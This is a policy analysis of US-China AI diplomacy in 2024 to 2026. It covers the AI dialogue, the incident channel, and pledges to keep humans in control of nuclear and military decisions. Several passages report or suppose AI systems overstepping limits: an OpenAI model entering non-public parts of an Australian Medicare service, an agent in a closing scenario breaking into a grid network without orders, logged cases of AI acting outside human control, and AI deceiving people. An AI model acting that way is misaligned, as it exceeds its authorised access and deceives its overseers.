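The second round never took place. Biden and Xi did make a pledge about nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, but after Trump returned to office the dialogue stopped and the State Department post that Center had held disappeared. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a chronology by four Chinese scholars, treats the 2023 agreement as still in effect during this gap. Its main evidence is that Trump and Xi listed AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in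 Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but that statement was too vague to commit either government to a meeting.

MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. The timing supports their view. By 6 May the Wall Street Journal was reporting that both governments were considering an official dialogue, and Bessent cited Mythos when he described how quickly models were improving. According to Fudan University's account of the Journal's report, the governments were considering three risks: unexpected failures of frontier models, autonomous weapons behaving in uncontrolled ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

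Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House published no matching statement. Asked on Fox News about joint guardrails, Trump replied, "That could be," and added that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite on CNBC, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep non-state groups from getting powerful models.

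Guo had announced a dialogue without saying what it was for, while Bessent gave a purpose and called the arrangement a protocol. The Chinese announcement was probably accurate, since both men expected talks. But the two governments had not yet published the same commitment, and an American official wanting to back out could have pointed out that Washington had never formally announced a commitment.

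### What changed under Bessent and He

By May the trade negotiators were also coordinating the AI talks, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. The American negotiators were Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Greer. Their Chinese counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States.

This gave the talks more political weight than they had in Geneva. Bessent is a cabinet member with direct access to Trump, and He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. Their teams had already met repeatedly over tariffs, so they did not need to build a new channel. Bessent also had contacts in the industry. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and their sources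 say companies trust him.

The new leaders had less expertise in AI. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. He Lifeng has influence in the state planning agency but does not run the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that clears AI services for public use. Before the autumn there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the Party commission above that regulator. Cai would have had more authority over AI policy than He Lifeng but no more technical knowledge.

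At the New York meeting on 20 September, AI was one item in a round of trade talks. Earlier that month, Reuters had quoted two people familiar with preparations for talks on AI safety. If they went ahead, these would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term, according to the summary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes consultations on the economy and trade, and mentions AI only in its last sentence, without giving details.

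China has confirmed only that the two sides discussed AI, so the details come from the US government alone. Bessent told Curi and Caputo beforehand that he was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", and that he expected to cover both open and closed models. During the talks he focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Afterwards he called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

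Having the same officials handle AI and trade also makes it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. The Fudan scholars expected the dialogue to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander want those controls kept out of the dialogue, because a safety discussion that might affect chip sales gives each side a reason to suspect the other's motives.

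### The September texts side by side

Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House. The state visit produced the only AI commitment of 2026 that appears in both governments' accounts. The White House posted *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at 11.29 p.m. Washington time on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its list of results less than seven hours later. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz quote the American wording.

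| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | "in November 2026" |
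| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The statements of purpose are identical apart from one letter, so negotiators almost certainly settled the English wording together. This makes the deal stronger than a pair of ordinary readouts, although neither government signed anything. Each government can use its preferred term at home. Since Trump uses SI for all AI, the difference in names probably does not change what the dialogue covers. The difference could matter later if an American official argued that SI meant only the most advanced systems.

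The difference in dates is small but practical, because the American wording allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording fixed the month. Both governments also referred to the "next" meeting, which suggests that they counted New York, or perhaps Geneva, as an earlier meeting.

Neither text names a delegation head or an agenda, and the only commitment with a date is to meet again. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit but cites analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That is a fair assessment of the AI provisions if the groups meet.

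US and Chinese officials soon expressed different ambitions for the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On 28 September Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the dialogue, and in the same answer called for the UN to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Both positions are compatible with an exchange of views, but not with a proposal to take a jointly drafted rule to the UN.

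### The plan for testing models, and the missing November session

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the speech. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Bessent expected both countries to share what works best for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also mentioned the channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

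Bessent expected to discuss testing models before release, but such testing appears in neither September text, so China had not promised to do it. An exchange of best practices would not oblige either country to test a model. In the United States, such testing is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers of the most powerful models for up to 30 days of access before release, mainly to measure how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The benchmark is classified because, according to Asia Society, publishing its thresholds could reveal American cyber capabilities. American officials could describe to China how they organise a test, but would be unlikely to share the test itself.

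Experts had already disagreed about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans too ambitious. They recommended that each government share its methods and act on its own judgement, without seeking concessions in return or trying to write "even shared norms". Bessent's agenda is closest to theirs. This approach is easier to start because neither side has to trust the other's promises, but either side can ignore what it learns.

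It was unclear who was responsible for the dialogue in China. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department", according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. This may have been a routine way to avoid the question, or it may have meant that the diplomats who had led in Geneva no longer ran the dialogue.

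Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent had said this meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent did not mention one either when he described the trip on CNBC the next day, although he announced an understanding about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

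By early December, no public account of a November session had emerged from either government. No list of participants, agenda or result is known. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, the two governments may have decided to count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or the session may have been delayed. If it was delayed, both governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce a new date.

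### The unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials met more regularly than the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and foreign scientists together in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. In Beijing the scientists recommended red lines for AI development, and in Shanghai they discussed AI systems that deceive people. The Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

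A separate dialogue on the digital economy ended on the day Trump and Xi met in Busan, and its consensus text was finished too late to influence their meeting. The National Committee on US-China Relations has published the text (NCUSCR, 2026), which records the participants' view that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". They also thought that high-level talks involving experts could protect both countries' interests in disputes over tariffs and rare earths. Bessent gave his November 2026 speech to the same committee, so the organisers had access to him, but this does not show that their text shaped his agenda.

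The influence of unofficial meetings is easier to trace through people than through documents. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. He and Yao have also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions working on AI risks. An idea from an unofficial meeting can therefore reach Chinese officials through someone they already consult. The route to US officials looks weaker. Asia Society found that US officials, including the government's model testers, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended.

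The three risks reported before the Beijing summit resemble subjects that these groups had discussed for years. But ministers at the AI summits and diplomats in Geneva had discussed them too, so the resemblance alone does not show where the official agenda came from. Neither September text refers to an unofficial proposal. The best-supported claim is that these groups' meetings have created a group of people who understand each other's technical terms and whom the governments could call on.

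### Distrust and weak bureaucracies

There are two competing explanations for why three years of contact have produced so little. One is that the governments distrust each other. The other, which Asia Society develops in most detail, is that neither government has an institution that can carry out what its president agrees to.

The two sides distrust each other. According to the Fudan scholars, American hawks suspect that China joins such talks to delay restrictions while it catches up. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, though it later lifted the order for one of them. A Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company's chief executive refused. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, which can sound in Washington like a request for American technology.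 Beijing sees American laboratories working closely with security agencies and concludes that they are becoming part of the national-security state.

Distrust was also visible just before and after the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before the meeting, asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning said that nobody should build closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

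Asia Society accepts that distrust is fundamental but argues that weak institutions may be the more immediate obstacle. It describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can make decisions about them.

The United States has no obvious agency to work with China on AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence service it is an awkward partner for China. The Energy Department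 has tested models for nuclear risks in classified settings since 2024, but it does not lead on AI policy.

In China, the internet regulator controls which AI services reach the public, the industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning agency directs investment, and the security services and the army have their own interests. No single body evaluates frontier risks with authority over the others. CnAISDA is the closest counterpart to CAISI, but it is a network and does no testing itself, although several of its members do. American testers might therefore have no direct counterpart among Chinese officials.

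The history gives some support to each explanation. The Geneva channel lapsed when a new American president took little interest in it and resumed when he wanted it back, although neither bureaucracy had solved its problems in the meantime. This suggests that the channel depended on political will, which distrust easily weakens, so the Asia Society's claim that poor staffing was the main reason it lapsed seems too strong. A body with more technical authority might have kept some contacts going through the change of government, but it could not have held official talks that the White House did not want.

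However, the trade talks show that distrust alone does not stop these governments from reaching detailed agreements. The two presidents distrust each other on trade too, yet by September their teams had agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and set up a board to manage them. Treasury, trade and commerce officials on both sides know their subject and have the authority to negotiate. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a tariff cut is easy to observe and reverse, whereas what one side learns about the other's models cannot be taken back.

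The two obstacles probably matter at different stages. Holding a meeting or naming a contact person takes little technical capacity, so the shortage of model testers would be an unlikely reason for a missed November session. But the two governments would need those testers to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and to measure it in the same way, and more goodwill between the presidents would not supply them. Asia Society expects the process, which began in May 2026, to take at least one to two years.

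Distrust would still limit what capable testers could do together, especially on cyberattacks, where the knowledge needed to test a model is also useful to an attacker. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse would be easier to start with. Neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties, American laboratories have experience testing for nuclear risks, and a Chinese safety framework issued in September 2025 lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the dangers. The two sides could first compare how they define those dangers, without giving each other access to a model.

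## The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and military force

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

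| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American account | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | Readout with the same commitment | Readout with a general call for human control of AI |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only major ones |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| Did both governments publish the commitment? | Yes | No |

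### What the two presidents affirmed in Lima

According to the White House readout of their meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published the same commitment in its own account. Both governments also said they should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. The matching accounts show that the two governments agreed, although neither president signed anything.

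The wording is narrow. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither had to change anything. The sentence comes in a passage about AI but does not mention AI, so it also rules out handing the decision to a simpler machine.

The United States, Britain and France had gone further two years earlier. In *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the promise to the people who detect an attack and advise the leader, and "executing" to those who carry out the order. The State Department used the same wording in the nuclear clause that it later dropped from its declaration on military AI.

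Little is publicly known about how China came to agree, and most of it comes from American sources. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command, but they announced none when they met near San Francisco. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three-power commitment. China did so in part six months later. The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform and execute that decision. Chinese negotiators may have insisted on the shorter version, or the Americans may have offered it because it was easier to accept.

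China had little to lose by pledging to keep humans in control. It has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it was thought to store most of its warheads away from its missiles, so it had no obvious use for a machine that could order a launch. The pledge also did not limit the size of its arsenal. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and cites this gap as a reason for China's reluctance to accept limits.

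### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on the American channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the presidents met. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which he described the same commitment in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
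- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

"SI" is the administration's term for AI. The first version covers every military decision, down to a single shot by an air-defence gun. The second covers only major actions, and the third only the start of a major operation. A government that wanted the fewest restrictions would choose the third.

Xi's remarks in the Chinese readout are more general and do not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, he wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as his own view, not as a joint decision, although its drafters wrote elsewhere that the two sides "agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship.

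Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding Bessent described. He told CNBC that competition was irrelevant "when it says that both sides agree". The "it" could refer to an unpublished document or just be loose phrasing. He also mentioned other safeguards without naming them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

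Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The two presidents very probably discussed human control in some form, since all three men mentioned AI limits or control afterwards. But the claim that Xi accepted a rule about military operations rests on the word of one American official, Bessent, who runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces.

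### One launch decision, step by step

A land-based missile launched from the other side of the world would take about half an hour to reach the United States. If American satellites detected what looked like missile launches, the president would have perhaps ten minutes to make a decision after the military had checked the data and briefed him. This gives the officers involved a strong reason to let software do whatever it can do faster than they can.

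In the first stage, warning, satellites detect heat, and a person or a program must decide whether it comes from a missile. In September 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he did not believe it. The Lima statement would let a government replace an officer in Petrov's position with a program that passed the alert directly up the chain of command. A better program might have recognised the reflection, but it might also fail on some pattern missing from its training data, and no officer would be there to question the alert.

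Next, staff compare the satellite data with radar and estimate how many missiles are coming, from where and at what targets. AI could combine all this into one figure, say a 94 per cent chance that the attack is real. The president would have no time to find out how the system had calculated that figure, and engineers could not have tested the system on a large set of real nuclear attacks, because none exists.

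Military advisers then recommend a response. An AI system could rank the options by expected casualties and the number of enemy weapons destroyed. It could also leave out waiting if its designers had assumed that any confirmed attack required a reply. The president would still choose, so the pledge would be kept, but automation bias and dwindling time would favour the top-ranked option.

The Lima statement directly covers only the order to use nuclear weapons. A machine may not make that decision, however good its record. The wording still leaves one difficult case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, and Russian officers have said that it remains in service. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision. If a government removed the crew and let software act on instructions that the leader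 had approved years before, it could claim that a human had made the decision in advance. A critic would answer that nobody controls a decision that no living person can reverse, and this answer better fits the statement's word "maintain".

After the order to launch, crews check that it is genuine and fire the missiles. Software could do both jobs, and could also reassign targets if some missiles failed. The Lima wording permits this once a person has given the order, although automating these jobs would remove the last people who could notice a forged message or refuse to act on it.

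| Stage | What AI might do without a person | Lima | 2022 three-power commitment | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Report a launch | Allowed | Person required if the step is critical | Probably allowed |
| Assessment | Judge that the attack is real | Allowed | Person required | Probably allowed |
| Recommendation | Rank the responses | Allowed | Person required | Probably allowed |
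| Order | Decide to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Execution | Send the order and fire | Allowed | Person required | Unclear |

The Lima pledge therefore does not rule out the most dangerous failure. A faulty system could report an attack, confirm its own report and recommend retaliation, leading a human with full control of the decision to start a nuclear war by mistake. The 2022 commitment covers this case better, but Britain, France and the United States each decide for themselves which actions are "critical" and what counts as involvement.

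### What counts as a major decision

The Shenzhen understanding would also apply to conventional weapons, and what it covers depends on the meaning of "major" and "involved". Air-defence systems on many warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Bessent's first version would require a person to take part in each decision to fire, which no navy would accept. His third would probably exempt this automatic fire as a small defensive action. A swarm of 500 drones might count as one major operation or 500 minor ones. A cyberattack that cut power to a city would have major effects, but a government could assign it to an intelligence agency and argue that it was not a military operation.

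"Involved" is a weaker word than "control". A commander who approves an offensive has been involved in launching it, even if software then selects every target. A chatbot reportedly helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One officer reviewing them all that day without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each, and would have been involved but had little chance of spotting a school on the list.

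American conduct elsewhere also makes the broad reading hard to believe. In September, according to anonymous sources, the United States rejected human review of AI-identified targets in the non-binding Geneva report. It would be odd for it to accept a wider rule from China eleven weeks later. The narrow reading, in which people start the large operations, fits both events.

### The General Assembly and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

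In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It covers the sensors and networks that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight, and to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The First Committee had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

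The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although they had written the 2022 commitment, which asks for much the same thing. Russia also voted against it, and China appears to have abstained. A likely common reason is that nuclear powers do not want the Assembly to define how they run their command systems or to ask for documents about them. They will promise human control, but in their own words. China's abstention is consistent with this, since China kept the Lima pledge without accepting the resolution's longer list of duties. The Trump administration's dislike of UN rules on AI may also explain the American vote, but it doesn't explain the British and French ones.

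The NPT is a possible forum for a stronger rule, though it does not currently regulate nuclear command systems. Under this 1968 treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promise to pursue disarmament, while the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members review the treaty about every five years and adopt conclusions by consensus. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, records that the 2026 conference ended without an agreed outcome document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The members therefore adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command, whatever individual delegations proposed.

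Success would still have left out some of the states with the most reason to automate. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A missile fired between India and Pakistan could arrive in under ten minutes, a third of the time in the American example, so each has more to gain from software that speeds up warning and assessment. The two countries fought as recently as May 2025, and Perry World House notes that the conflict escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

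### Russia and the three-leader meeting

Russia did not join the 2022 commitment or the Lima statement, and it voted against the General Assembly's resolution. But President Vladimir Putin has spoken in favour of AI safety in general. In September 2026 he welcomed a Chinese initiative for countries to cooperate on developing AI and preventing its risks, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин: Россия приветствует инициативу КНР по объединению усилий в сфере ИИ* (2026).

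Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time on 19 November, in Shenzhen, which offered a chance to include Russia. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, had expired in February. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, saw the meeting as a possible start to a three-way arms control agreement. The South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the leaders might agree on controlling AI in nuclear command. One source said Beijing had suggested discussing nuclear transparency instead of holding full talks on strategic stability.

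Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, did not believe the report. In *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026), he told Lenta.ru that China had never shown interest in nuclear transparency and was even less interested in numerical limits. He thought working-level discussions at the UN were enough for now. Stefanovich does not speak for the Russian government, but his preference for not raising the subject to the presidential level is consistent with the government's votes.

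He was largely right about the result. The three leaders published a joint declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials in international courts, and nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date for it (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Washington also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (The White House, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, although the Lima sentence would have fitted easily into its nuclear paragraph.

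Putin said at his press conference that the three had discussed AI and all broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of it so that they did not threaten security, according to RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026), a report from Russian state media. This is one leader's summary of a private conversation, and the quoted remarks neither mention nuclear weapons in this context nor name a rule. Putin also said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, as Reuters reported, so compliance with even a sentence on AI would have been voluntary.

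The promised dialogue could still cover AI in warning systems, which is a nuclear risk. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in contact at the working level, but officials would have to choose to put the subject on the agenda because the declaration does not require it.

### Whether a pledge to do nothing new is worth having

Critics argue that these pledges forbid only what nobody intended to do. No leader is known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons without permission, since the leader would lose control of the state's most important decision. American policy already required a human role before Lima. Stefanovich also complained in his interview that nobody was ready for serious transparency and that well-meaning slogans raised more questions than they settled while the technology was moving so fast. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association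 in Washington, made a similar criticism of the three leaders' nuclear declaration, telling Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

The criticism is correct now but may not be for long. The Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. That would replace a slow system with one in which minutes matter, giving Chinese commanders a reason to automate that they did not have when their warheads were in storage. A rule is easiest to agree on before anyone has built what it forbids, because no military has to give anything up.

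Defenders of the pledges also see them as a reference point for later rules. Perry World House thinks countries may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other AI or nuclear questions, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. The history of the sentence about nuclear war gives this argument some support. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The five nuclear powers of the NPT repeated the sentence in January 2022. Within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had put his nuclear forces on special alert. Other leaders could still quote the sentence to him, but it did not stop him from making nuclear threats. In the 1980s, the negotiations that followed on missile counts and inspections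 achieved far more than the sentence had.

The Lima statement has not yet led to anything comparable. The United States and China did not vote for the General Assembly's longer version in 2025, and in Shenzhen neither the Chinese readout nor the three-power declaration repeated the Lima statement. Bessent's remarks suggest that the idea survived a change of president in Washington, which is useful, but negotiators cannot build on his wording because only the American side has said it publicly.

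A modest next step would be to extend the pledge from launch orders to attack warnings. Each government could publicly promise that people will confirm an attack with two independent types of sensor, such as satellites and radar, before anyone asks the leader to respond. The United States has long described this as its practice, so it would give up little, and China could adopt the rule while it is still building its new warning system. Outsiders could not check the software, because states hide their command systems from hackers and inspectors alike. But the promise would specify who must do what at the warning stage, where Petrov made his decision. The Lima statement leaves that to each government.

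## The US-China channel for AI incidents and its precedents

The White House announced the channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same commitment the next day. The two governments have publicly agreed on nothing else about the channel. By early December neither had named anyone to run it, and there was no public sign that it was working.

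### What the governments announced and what they left open

On 20 September in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The summit texts appeared that week, so negotiators had little time to write procedures.

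Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure. The channel would not slow AI development in either country, and it has no enforcement or verification. Its usefulness therefore depends on practical details, none of which the governments have published.

The two governments have not defined an incident, as Stan noted of the American text. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays American press reports that only events threatening serious harm to national security would qualify. The examples were sabotage by an out-of-control AI; nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; technology leaks; and attacks on critical infrastructure. Some threshold is necessary, because officials alerted to every case would soon stop reading the alerts carefully. The Centre for Long-Term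 Resilience, a British think tank that the commentary cites, logged 306 cases of AI acting outside human control in July 2026 alone, about ten a day, and most did no real damage.

It is also unclear who decides whether an event crosses the threshold. Either government can stay silent about an embarrassing case if each judges for itself, but judging together requires them to talk before the first alert. Huxiu's commentator thinks China worries most that Washington will write the definition alone and then use it to demand explanations.

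Neither government has said who would answer a call on the channel. Trade negotiators have handled the AI talks so far, but a finance or trade official is not the obvious person to call in an emergency such as a hacked power station.

Bessent expected each side to notify the other "swiftly", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him, but he did not specify a number of hours. A case between two allies suggests how slow notification can be without a deadline. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

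Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes notification procedures, shared definitions, routine exchanges of information and a joint review after each incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from logogram, recommends a voluntary line limited to technical facts, with regular non-emergency messages to keep both sides practiced in using it. Lawfare has suggested an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. This would take less time and effort than setting up a new line, but China has sometimes left the existing military lines unanswered.

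### Whether the channel was working by December 2026

Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the channel as still at the concept stage, according to Huxiu. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but did not say that they had done so, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Eight days later, in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) still hoped that the Shenzhen summit would bring progress towards "making that channel a reality". The public accounts of that summit do not mention the channel opening.

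Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers privately, but a company is usually the first to learn the facts about an AI incident, and it cannot report them to a government contact it does not know exists.

### An unordered break-in, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can attack a simulated power network. Someone has left the test machine connected to the internet. At 01.40 Beijing time, lunchtime in Washington, the agent breaks into the real control network of a Chinese provincial grid operator, though nobody ordered it to.

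At 02.30 the operator's engineers notice strange commands coming from rented servers in Virginia. They cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or an American intelligence agency is behind them, because state hackers also rent commercial servers. If the same network supplies a military base, the army will also want to know who sent the commands. Al-Sayed warns that an intrusion into systems entangled with military or nuclear command could lead to nuclear escalation. Intrusions into American systems are dangerous too, since the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

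At 03.00 the company's staff read the agent's log and see what has happened. They cut its connection at 03.20. The channel connects two governments, but neither has the facts yet. The company has to tell its government, and its lawyers may want to wait. Al-Sayed points out that American regulation of AI models is light and that some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves.

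Suppose the company calls Washington at 03.30. An official must decide whether the event is serious enough to use the channel, which is easy for a power grid, and then check what the US can truthfully deny. If an American intelligence service has secret access to the same grid, saying "no US agency is in your network" would be a lie that China might later expose, so the official can safely deny only this intrusion.

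The first message goes out at 04.10. It would need at least six things:

| Content | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | Server addresses, and activity since 01.40 Beijing time | Confusing it with some other intrusion |
| Who did it, and on whose orders | A company's AI agent, during a test; no US agency ordered or directed it | Reading it as a state attack |
| Whether it continues | The company cut the connection at 03.20; please report any later activity | Expecting a second wave and striking first |
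| How to remove it | The accounts it created and the files it left behind | Suspecting that Washington wants to keep the access |
| What nobody knows yet | Whether it changed any settings or copied itself elsewhere | Treating a later discovery as proof of lying |
| What happens next | A named duty officer, and another message at 05.30 | Reading silence as deception |

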